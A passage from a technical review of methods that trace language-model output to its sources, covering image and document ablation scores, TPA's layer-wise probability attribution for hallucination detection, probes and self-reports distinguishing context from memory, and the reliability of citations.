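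Dependence on the image can fall even when the model is using the image properly. A model might sensibly solve a geometry problem by writing down the lengths and angles first and then calculating with them. The later steps can take the numbers from the text, so their scores would be low even if every number originally came from the diagram.

### Words that take the image's content from earlier words

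Every score in this family can miss a word's dependence on the image, as PECoRe missed "taxés", because the runs with and without the image contain the same preceding words. Suppose a model describes a photograph with "A horse stands by the fence. The horse is wearing a saddle." Without the photograph, the probability of the first "horse" might fall from 0.70 to 0.05, but the probability of the second might fall only from 0.95 to 0.94, because "horse" already appears in the text. If the photograph showed a cow instead and the model wrote a new description, both mentions would probably change. The second "horse" depends on the photograph through the first, and the score doesn't measure this indirect dependence.

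The mathematics of KL divergence explains where the credit goes. If Sₜ is the full divergence at token t, then

KL( whole response with the image ‖ whole response without it ) = E[ Σₜ Sₜ ],

where E is the average over responses that the model writes with the image. The scores thus add up to the image's total effect on the text, but each piece of information counts only once, where it first changes a prediction. A response that mentions the horse five times gives nearly all the credit to the first mention. The 3.2% of tokens that hold 74.1% of the score may therefore be mostly the places where visual information enters the text, and many of the remaining tokens could repeat it or draw conclusions from it.

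Cho and colleagues provide some evidence that a written description can take over from the image in this way. They replaced the image with the model's own written answers to questions about it, such as what length the diagram gives for a line. They then changed these answers, for instance from 10 to 11, and kept the original response fixed. The predictions for the 3.2% of tokens that had depended most on the image shifted over 17 times as much as those for the other tokens.

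This does not show where the low-scoring words came from. Their predictions barely shifted when the facts changed, but the response still contained the original numbers, and the model could have based later words on those. A more direct test would be to hide the photograph, change the first "horse" in the response to "cow", and measure how far the probability of the second "horse" falls. A large fall would mean that the model based the second mention on the first, so the second depends on the photograph only through the first.

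Until someone makes that check, a low score is weak evidence that a detail was invented. In captions of 5,000 photographs, Ye and colleagues found that objects missing from the photograph scored lower on average than those present. That fits the idea that models often invent objects based on patterns learned in training. But a second mention of a real horse can score as low as a first mention of an invented crowd.

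## Tracing a word's probability to its source, by part of speech

Next-token probability attribution (TPA) traces a word's probability through the model's layers, whereas with-and-without comparisons use only the predictions from two runs. In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this method to detect answers that are inconsistent with the documents the model received. It splits each token's probability into seven contributions and averages them by part of speech, because a contribution that is normal for "the" may be suspicious for a name.

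TPA extends *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier detector that linked unsupported answers to two causes. Some attention heads fail to preserve information from the documents, and some late feed-forward layers add too much from memory. A feed-forward layer processes the vector at each position separately, and researchers often treat these layers as a store of learned facts. Lu and colleagues argue that these two causes leave out other influences, such as the question and the model's own earlier output.

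### Contributions that add up exactly

A language model keeps a vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it twice. Attention adds information from the text so far, and then the feed-forward network adds its output. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation) and uses it to score every token in the vocabulary.

TPA does this scoring early. After each change, it computes the probability the token would have if the model stopped there:

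Φ(h, y) = softmax(hW)_y

Here h is the current vector, y is the token, W is the matrix that turns vectors into scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. Each change's contribution is the difference in Φ before and after it.

Suppose a model has received a match report according to which Novak won the final in Lisbon, but it writes "Novak won the final in Porto." In an invented model with only two layers, the probability of "Porto" might develop like this:

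| Step | Probability of "Porto" afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Final normalisation | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The initial embedding is the vector for the latest token, "in", before any layer has processed it. Attention contributes 0.15 in total, and the feed-forward layers contribute 0.50. The sum is exact because each step starts from the probability where the previous one ended.

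But the sum would still be exact even if the intermediate probabilities were meaningless, because they all cancel. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) warn in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that scoring the vocabulary directly from a middle layer can be unreliable, because that layer's vectors may be organised differently from those of the last layer. They therefore first apply a learned correction to each layer. TPA uses no such correction, and its formula for Φ also leaves out the final normalisation.

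That omission makes the normalisation's contribution hard to interpret. Suppose "Porto" and "Lisbon" are the only candidates, and "Porto" scores 1 point higher than "Lisbon" before normalisation and 3 points higher afterwards. The probability of "Porto" rises from 0.73 to 0.95. TPA attributes the entire 0.22 increase to normalisation, which only enlarged a preference that other layers created. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last feed-forward layer, including some in Llama 2 7B, that adjust the model's confidence through this normalisation. TPA would attribute much of their effect to the normalisation instead of the feed-forward layers.

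### From a head to the retrieved text

TPA divides attention's contribution among four sources: the question, the retrieved text, the earlier output and the current token. The current token is the latest one in the text so far, not the one the model is about to write.

The first division is among the attention heads. TPA calculates how much each head h adds to the token's score before softmax, Δz. This calculation is exact, apart from the missing normalisation, because the heads' outputs simply add up. Each head then receives the share

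share of head h = exp(Δz_h) / Σⱼ exp(Δzⱼ).

If two heads in layer 1 add 2 and 0 to the score for "Porto", their shares are 88% and 12%. The layer's attention contribution is 0.10, so the heads receive 0.088 and 0.012.

TPA then splits each head's amount among the sources in proportion to attention weight. Suppose the first head gives 10% of its attention to the question, 40% to the retrieved text, 30% to the earlier output and 20% to "in". The retrieved text receives 0.40 × 0.088 = 0.035. TPA repeats this for every head and layer and adds up the results.

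The totals still match the token's probability, but both divisions are approximations. Lu and colleagues support the first with a derivation in which a head's effect is roughly proportional to Δz. They use exponentials because proportional shares become unstable when the heads' effects nearly cancel. But if one of 32 heads adds 0.5 and the others add nothing, the exponential formula gives that head only 5% of the credit. When attention lowers a token's probability, the formula assigns the largest share of the fall to the head that added most to the token's score. In the example, if the probability fell by 0.10, the head that added 2 to the score for "Porto" would receive −0.088.

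The second division assumes that attention weights show where information came from. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a weight only multiplies a vector, which can be large or small. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 passes on less than a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 4. The vectors also mix information from several positions. By a late layer, the vector at "in" may contain "Lisbon", which an earlier layer copied from the report. TPA still counts attention to "in" as attention to the current token.

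The first token of the input poses a further problem because it often receives attention as an "attention sink". *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), a study of wrong citations, criticises ReDeEP for not separating this attention from attention to the evidence. In TPA's formulas, the question starts at the first position, so attention to the sink counts towards the question.

### One sentence, word by word

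The table applies the seven-way split to the whole sentence. All figures are invented, and those for "Porto" match the example above.

| Word | Part of speech | Initial embedding | Question | Retrieved text | Earlier output | Current token | Feed-forward | Normalisation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Novak" | proper noun | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
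| "won" | verb | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| "the" | determiner | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "final" | noun | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| "in" | preposition | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| "Porto" | proper noun | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The feed-forward contribution is higher for "the" than for "Porto", so no single cut-off on that column can isolate "Porto". Among the proper nouns, however, "Porto" has a clearly higher contribution than "Novak". TPA therefore evaluates function words separately instead of discarding them with a fixed list.

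Software labels each word with one of 18 parts of speech, and the pieces of a split word inherit its label. TPA then averages each of the seven contributions within each part of speech, which gives 126 numbers per answer. A classifier made of many decision trees learns from labelled answers which combinations of these numbers indicate unsupported content. The classifier therefore also learns what is normal for a proper noun, and this can differ between models.

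If the model had correctly written "Lisbon", with the same contributions as "Novak", the feed-forward average would have been 0.27 over the whole sentence and 0.15 for proper nouns. With "Porto", both averages are 0.33, so the error raises the proper-noun average three times as much as the whole-sentence average.

Averaging still dilutes errors in longer answers. If "Porto" were one of twelve proper nouns and the other eleven resembled "Novak", the average of all twelve would be only 0.18. TPA also gives one verdict per answer, so it does not identify "Porto" as the wrong word.

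Gupta and colleagues provide some independent support for treating parts of speech differently. In four open models, determiners, prepositions and punctuation became the top prediction in earlier layers, on average, than nouns, verbs and adjectives did. Part of the reason is that early layers tend to predict common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the first layer's top predictions but only about a third of the final ones. These results show that function words normally follow a different pattern, but they don't show that feed-forward layers cause it.

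### How well it detects unsupported answers

Lu and colleagues tested TPA on two datasets. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported content in answers to questions, news summaries and texts written from structured data. Dolly (AC) is much smaller, with 100 examples, and covers summarisation, question answering and information extraction. They compared TPA with 18 other methods, which included asking another language model to check the answer, measuring uncertainty and analysing internal states.

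The table gives the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported answer above a random supported one. NoVo, one of the strongest competing methods, uses the size of selected attention heads' outputs. The ReDeEP figures are for the version that scores passages instead of single tokens.

| Dataset | Model | TPA | ReDeEP | NoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
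| RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B | 0.868 | 0.824 | 0.851 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.826 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral 7B | 0.910 | – | 0.842 |
| RAGTruth | Qwen3 8B | 0.824 | – | 0.792 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 7B | 0.713 | 0.795 | 0.642 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 13B | 0.816 | 0.842 | 0.691 |
| Dolly | Llama 3 8B | 0.761 | 0.735 | 0.742 |

On RAGTruth, TPA has the highest AUC of these three for every model except Llama 3. The Qwen3 result is less certain because a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled those answers. Its labels matched human labels for 82% of a sample.

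The Dolly results are weaker than Lu and colleagues suggest. They list AUCs of 0.51, 0.58 and 0.37 for ReDeEP, but these appear to be Pearson correlations from Sun and colleagues' results, copied into the wrong column. The table instead uses the AUCs that Sun and colleagues reported, and on these ReDeEP beats TPA for both Llama 2 models. TPA still has the better F1 on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.

Like MIRAGE's agreement with annotators, these scores measure whether the documents support the answer, not whether TPA has traced the words correctly. A detector can judge support without tracing words to their source. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) has a separate model read the documents and the finished answer, then gives that model's internal states to a classifier. With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, this reached an AUC of 0.83 on RAGTruth without access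 to the model that wrote the answer. The reader's internal states cannot show how another model chose its words, so they must reflect how well the answer fits the documents. TPA's contributions could be useful for the same reason.

Comparing each word's probability with and without the retrieved documents would test the tracing directly. If TPA is right, words with a high contribution from the retrieved text should lose the most probability when the documents are removed.

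### What the part-of-speech step adds

To isolate this step, Lu and colleagues replaced the 126 numbers with simpler summaries. One version averaged each contribution over the whole answer, which left seven numbers. Another also included each contribution's standard deviation. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Model | Averages only | With standard deviations | By part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
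| RAGTruth | Llama 2 7B | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.724 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2 13B | 0.751 | 0.765 | 0.798 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 3 8B | 0.746 | 0.754 | 0.784 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral 7B | 0.849 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 7B | 0.677 | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| Dolly | Llama 2 13B | 0.583 | 0.601 | 0.808 |
| Dolly | Llama 3 8B | 0.595 | 0.587 | 0.753 |

The part-of-speech version outperforms both simpler versions in every comparison. On RAGTruth, it beats the better of the two by a modest 0.8 to 3.3 points. Its gains on Dolly are larger but come from only 100 examples.

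Some of the gain may come from which parts of speech an answer contains rather than from attribution. TPA enters zeros for any part of speech that an answer lacks, so the classifier can detect, for instance, whether the answer contains numerals. If answers with numerals contain more errors, that alone would improve its predictions. Shuffling the part-of-speech labels among the words of each answer would test this, because it would preserve which parts of speech occur but break their link to the contributions.

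In a separate ablation, removing the normalisation's contribution lowered F1 by 5.8% for Llama 3, while removing the current token's contribution slightly improved the results for Mistral. Lu and colleagues also used SHAP to find which features the classifier relied on most. For Llama 2 and Mistral, a low contribution from the retrieved text to nouns was a strong sign of unsupported content. For Llama 3, the retrieved text's contribution to prepositions ranked highest, which is another reason to treat prepositions as more than grammar.

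The normalisation's contribution to numerals is harder to explain, because a high value was associated with unsupported content in Llama 2 7B but with supported content in Llama 2 13B. Lu and colleagues suggest that larger models may use normalisation differently. Whatever the reason, a rule learned from one model may fail on another, even within the same family. The feed-forward contribution to names is the example that motivates the method, but it is not among the features they single out.

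### Does a feed-forward contribution mean memory?

Evidence suggests that some feed-forward layers supply stored facts. Sun and colleagues found that amplifying the late layers they had linked to unsupported answers changed the probability of truthful answers significantly more than amplifying other layers did. *ParamMute* (2025) reports that suppressing selected feed-forward layers made models rely less on memory, but suppressing those near the input made the models much worse at using the documents. TPA adds all feed-forward layers together, so its total mixes layers that supply facts with layers that help the model read.

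Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, explain how a feed-forward layer can process the context. The layer handles one position at a time, but attention has already mixed information from other positions into the vector the layer receives. The layer can then strengthen some of that information and weaken the rest. In tests on small models such as BERT and GPT-2, they found that feed-forward layers changed which input tokens mattered most, for instance by emphasising links between the pieces of a word. If attention brings "Lisbon" into the vector weakly and a feed-forward layer amplifies it, TPA attributes the rise in probability to the feed-forward layer, although the information came from the report.

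Whether these layers store facts is also debatable. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) notes that the original research found neurons responding to shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end with the letter "a". Later researchers extended this to facts, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. For "the", a high feed-forward contribution may well reflect a pattern of wording rather than a fact. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) argues that even knowing where a fact is stored does not explain how the model retrieves it and turns it into an answer.

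Dassen and colleagues had two Llama models write reports with numbered citations and measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward layer added as the model wrote the citation number. In both models, the vectors were longer for correct citations than for wrong ones. They suggest that the model's memory was confirming what it had read. The length of a vector does not show whether it made the number more or less likely, so the finding does not directly contradict TPA, but it makes a general rule that feed-forward activity signals an error hard to defend. If the match report had placed the final in Porto, the same 0.50 might mean only that the model already had the result in its memory.

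## Facts found both in the document and in the model's memory

Suppose a language model is given a document containing the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The document supports the answer, but the model would almost certainly have given it anyway. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.99 with the document and 0.97 without it, the KL divergence is 0.009, counting all other words as a single alternative. A cut-off of 0.10 would class "Paris" as knowledge-driven, and MIRAGE, which selects tokens by the same comparison, would probably cite nothing for it.

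Suppose the document also names the director of a small museum, who does not appear in the model's training data. The document might raise the probability of her name from 0.001 to 0.95. The model may have taken both facts from the document in the same way, and the scores may differ only because one fact was already in its memory. "Snow" in Ambsdorf's snowboarding example could be a similar case, since a picture can show snow while the answer "snowboarding" already makes the word likely.

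### Two sufficient causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies an example from philosophy to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Similarly, if the document and the model's memory are both active and each is enough to produce "Paris", there is no single answer to which one the model used.

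In another version, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Suzy's rock broke the bottle, but without her throw the bottle would still have broken, because Billy's rock would have hit it. Likewise, a model might take "Paris" from the document when its memory could have supplied the word, or take it from memory without using the document. The with-and-without comparison can give the same low score in all these cases.

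Mueller cites evidence that some parts of a network take over when researchers switch off others. As of 2024, however, nobody had shown two fully redundant causes acting at once in a large language model. He expects the effects of several causes to add up more often, so that each has a measurable share. Such a share can be hard to see when the probability is near 1. In the "Paris" example, the document raises the probability by only 0.02, but the odds triple, from about 32:1 to 99:1. *ContextCite* (2024), which introduced an attribution method of the same name, measures effects on the logarithm of the odds, where this change is easier to see. But tripled odds show only that the document added something to what the model already had.

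Shapley values can divide the credit between the document and the model's memory, but they don't show which one the model used. In this calculation, the document and the memory are two players, and the outcome is 1 if the model answers "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The outcome is 1 with either player alone or with both. The document therefore adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, one half. The value would be the same if the model ignored the document whenever its memory was enough, because the calculation uses only the outcomes. The calculation also requires a run without the memory, and researchers cannot remove a fact from the weights as easily as a sentence from a document.

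Inspecting the model's components may not help much in telling which source a word came from. According to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), a component does not have to belong exclusively to one source, so activity in a component linked to memory would not rule out the document.

### What further interventions can show

Mueller recommends testing a suspected cause in both directions, by removing it where it is present and adding it where it is absent. Trinh and colleagues do this with passages of a document, measuring how much of the document's benefit the top-ranked passages provide on their own and how much is lost without them. In one test with the model Qwen3-32B, the three highest-ranked of six passages provided the entire gain in accuracy. Removing them eliminated only 44% of that gain, so the other three passages could supply more than half. A removal test alone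 would have made the top three look much less useful than they were.

ContextCite handles this kind of redundancy by removing random subsets of the document, each about half its size, and fitting a linear model to the results. If two passages state a fact that the language model does not know, removing only one of them changes little. But in some runs one passage is missing and the output depends on the other, so both can receive credit. The method cannot do the same for "Paris", because the language model's memory is present in every run.

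Changing the fact, as Abbas and colleagues did in their substitution test, is more informative than removing it. However, it shows only which source the model relies on when the document and its memory disagree, and the model may behave differently when they agree.

The results depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the test classified 4.6% of claims as coming from memory when the dates were 2 to 5 years apart, 8.2% when they were 18 to 40 years apart, and 16.3% when they were 120 to 200 years apart. The model's original answers were the same each time, so the test cannot be measuring only where those answers came from. In about a quarter of the records for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, the output included the false date, the date from the model's memory and an objection to the source.

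Copies of the original fact left in the document can also distort the result. In an earlier version of the test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles. Changing the titles too roughly halved the measured rates, which suggests that some answers that seemed to come from memory had come from a title.

### Sorting passages by their attribution scores

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can distinguish facts in the document from facts in the model's weights. To control which facts were in the weights, they fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they gathered three passages from this collection, labelled "in-weights", and three from a collection they had left out of the training, labelled "in-context". GPT-4o joined the six passages into one document.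 The training worked, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy without any document from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Four attribution methods were extended to predict these labels, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM. AttriBoT estimates how far the answer's log-probability falls when a single passage is removed. TracLLM repeatedly splits the document in half and keeps the highest-scoring parts until single passages remain. It scores each part both by removing it and by giving the model only that part.

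*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores a vector for the text before each document token, together with the token itself. When the model generates "Paris", the method finds the most similar stored vectors and takes a vote among their tokens to predict the next word. A document token can receive positive credit only if it matches the generated one. Because the method removes tokens from the vote, not from the model's input, "Paris" in the document can score highly even if the model already knew the answer.

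For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, Trinh and colleagues use a cut-off that depends on the number of passages, k. If sᵢ is the score of passage i, its share is

shareᵢ = max(sᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sⱼ, 0).

A passage counts as in-context if its share is at least 1/k, and as in-weights otherwise. The reasoning is that if removing a relevant passage hardly matters, the model's memory probably covers its content.

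For ContextCite and TracLLM, they instead use p, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the model can recover the answer without the document. They divide each positive score by the highest score to get r, and label the passage in-context if r is at least p(1 − r). This is equivalent to r being at least p / (1 + p), so the cut-off rises from 0 to 0.5 as p rises from 0 to 1. The table applies both rules to six invented scores, with p = 0.9, which gives a cut-off of 0.47 for r.

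| Passage | Score | Share | Label by the 1/k rule | r | Label by the rule with p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 60% | in-context | 1.00 | in-context |
| B | 0.6 | 20% | in-context | 0.33 | in-weights |
| C | 0.3 | 10% | in-weights | 0.17 | in-weights |
| D | 0.2 | 7% | in-weights | 0.11 | in-weights |
| E | 0.1 | 3% | in-weights | 0.06 | in-weights |
| F | 0.0 | 0% | in-weights | 0.00 | in-weights |

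Dividing all the scores by 100 would not change any of the labels. PECoRe's relative cut-off has the same weakness. Under either rule, the highest-scoring passage counts as in-context whenever its score is positive, even if the model could have answered perfectly without the document. Passage F counts as in-weights whether the model knows its content or the passage is irrelevant to the question.

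None of the methods could sort the passages. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and the best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley with LLaMA 3 8B. A better cut-off would not have helped. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, the scores of the two groups overlapped so much that the AUC was about 0.5 for every method.

The labels may explain part of this failure, because they record where the researchers found a passage, not what the model used. The in-weights passages were also in the document, so the model could have read them there, as with "Paris". The test also included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer correctly without a document. It needed none of the passages to answer them, so removing an in-context passage might have as little effect as removing an in-weights one.

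Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning gives stronger evidence that knowledge affects the scores. Scores fell for the three methods that use the answer's log-probability, while TokenShapley's barely changed. All four methods ranked the passages differently after fine-tuning. The average overlap between the old and new rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where identical rankings score 1 and two random orderings of six passages average about 0.33. Fine-tuning another model on unrelated texts would show how much of this change comes from learning the facts rather than from fine-tuning in general.

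### Training a probe on cases with one source

A different approach is to start with answers that could have come from only one source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset of such cases, AttriWiki, from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software finds the named entities in a passage, such as people and places. GPT-4o-mini picks up to three and leaves out numbers and dates.
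2. The program asks the target model for each name in three different ways, without the passage. A single correct answer is enough for the name to count as known.
3. If the name is known, GPT-4o-mini deletes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If it is unknown, the name stays and GPT-4o-mini deletes another entity, so a deletion does not give the source away.
4. The model completes a sentence such as "The [description] is called", and the program records its hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute.

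Brink and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these vectors. If h_ℓ is the vector from layer ℓ, the probe computes

p(memory) = σ( w · Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ + b ).

The probe learns the layer weights α_ℓ, which sum to 1, along with w and b. The table shows results for three models. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two sources. The last two columns use questions from other datasets, and the probe reads the first generated token. SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer, while WebQuestions has no passages.

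| Model | AttriWiki, first generated token (macro F1) | AttriWiki, last token of the name (macro F1) | SQuAD (accuracy) | WebQuestions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Classifiers that saw only the text of the AttriWiki passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording reveals some of the answer but not most of it. The transfer results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would also do well on both datasets. Brink and colleagues tested for this by pairing facts the model knew with unrelated passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of these answers to memory.

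In a harder test, the unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's wording. The simpler probe's accuracy for Llama fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54. Both probes evidently respond in part to whether the answer appears in the text. On another dataset, where the prompt contradicted the model's memory, the simpler probe's macro F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, but its scores were much lower for facts about companies.

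When the model knew the answer and the passage also stated it, as in the "Paris" case, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models mostly rely on the passage in such cases, but the evidence doesn't establish this. In the probe's training data, the answer appeared in the passage in every document-based example and in none of the memory-based ones. The probe may therefore have learned to detect a relevant passage that contains the answer, whether or not the model used it. It also had no way to indicate that both sources contributed.

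Even the training labels are somewhat uncertain. A model may fail to recall a name in three attempts but still recognise it in a passage, so its memory could help it write a name labelled as unknown. Brink and colleagues call their recall test a proxy. Counting a name as known after a single correct answer makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out. The dataset also covers only named entities, so it has no examples for words such as "near" or "holding", or for a clause about the rules of tennis. The method needs a separate probe for each new model, and Brink and colleagues found that it works poorly on text without a clear name to examine.

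A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims that the prompt presented either as certain or as a rumour. They looked for a direction in the hidden states that distinguished the two presentations. A direction learned from facts about states did so almost perfectly for facts about countries, and the reverse also worked. But changing the hidden states along these directions at a single layer hardly affected whether the model followed the claim or its memory. Changing eight layers along directions learned on the task itself reproduced 30% to 68% of the effect of the presentation.

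### Asking the model which source it used

The simplest method is to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context or Knowledge* with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then had to report whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from its memory ("knowledge"). When asked for the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" with or without a relevant document. They reported "context" if the document stated the answer and "knowledge" if the document was about something else.

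The researchers considered three explanations for these reports. The model might reread the document when asked, judge whether the answer fits its stored knowledge, or rely on a trace left when it answered. Such a trace could be in the cache, where a model keeps two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. Later tokens draw on these vectors through attention. The same word can have different cached vectors depending on the text before it, so researchers can change the vectors without changing the words.

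Afendulev and colleagues changed parts of the cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source. The results were the same for all four models.

| Change to the cache | Source reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a document that stated a false answer | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the answer | 0% |
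| Replace the vectors for the question and answer with those from a run with the other report | 100% |
| Replace them with those from a run under the same condition | 0% |

The models could quote the replacement documents, so they had access to them, but they still did not change their reports. When vectors were exchanged between runs, the question and answer had identical wording and the document stayed the same. With paragraphs from Wikipedia, 97% to 100% of reports followed the exchanged vectors. Neither rereading the document nor judging the answer by its wording can therefore explain the reports. They depend on what the model computed while it processed the question and answer.

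In the two smaller models, the researchers also found a direction in the cached values that separated runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. Moving the values along this direction reversed at least 98.9% of the reports, while random directions reversed at most 1.1%. When they applied the same change while the model was answering, the answer itself switched in 51% to 85% of cases, even though the instructions favoured the other source. For example, it changed from "Tokyo" in the document to "Paris" from memory. The trace therefore has some connection to the choice of source, beyond labelling it for later questions.

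These results do not show that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues included only runs in which the model gave the answer and report they expected, and they expected "context" whenever the document stated the answer. But they had checked that the models knew these answers without the document. A report of "context" for "Paris" could mean that the model took the word from the document, or only that the document contained it. They tried to separate the two by keeping the document the same and changing the instructions about whether to trust it, but the answers then changed too. They leave open whether the trace records which evidence was available, which the model used, or both.

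### Letting a model mark its own words

If a model were asked to mark the knowledge-based words in its explanation, its marks might draw on a similar trace and so carry information about how it wrote those words. However, Afendulev and colleagues tested one report about one short answer. Marking an explanation requires a separate judgement for many words, some of which repeat or follow from earlier ones. A second model that marked the finished explanation would have to rely on its own processing of the text, which may differ from the first model's.

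Citations are the closest thing in current use to marks showing whether words come from the input or from the model's knowledge, and they are not encouraging. Abbas and colleagues compared how often models cited a document for claims from memory and for claims from the documents.

| Model | Claims from memory with a citation | Claims from the documents with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95% | 94% |
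| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 98% |

A citation is therefore almost no evidence that a model took a claim from the document rather than from memory. The models were following a format that calls for citations, so they might do better if the format also let them mark a claim as coming from memory.

A model's choice of which document to cite can be unreliable too. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) adapted the test in which Wallat and colleagues inserted a model's own statements into other documents. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the plot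 summary instead.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on one based on other web pages. Without the added words, the prompt was identical to the original, so the rate was zero. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The test shows that citations can follow wording, but not that the model ignored the added words when it answered. The passage it first cited was still in the prompt, so it is unclear which of the two the model used.

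A more useful instruction would ask for up to two marks on each factual word, one if the document states it and one if the model could have written it without the document. "Paris" would get both marks, the museum director's name would get only the first, and a remembered fact that the document never mentions would get only the second. People can check the first mark by reading the document, and the second by removing the document and asking the model again.
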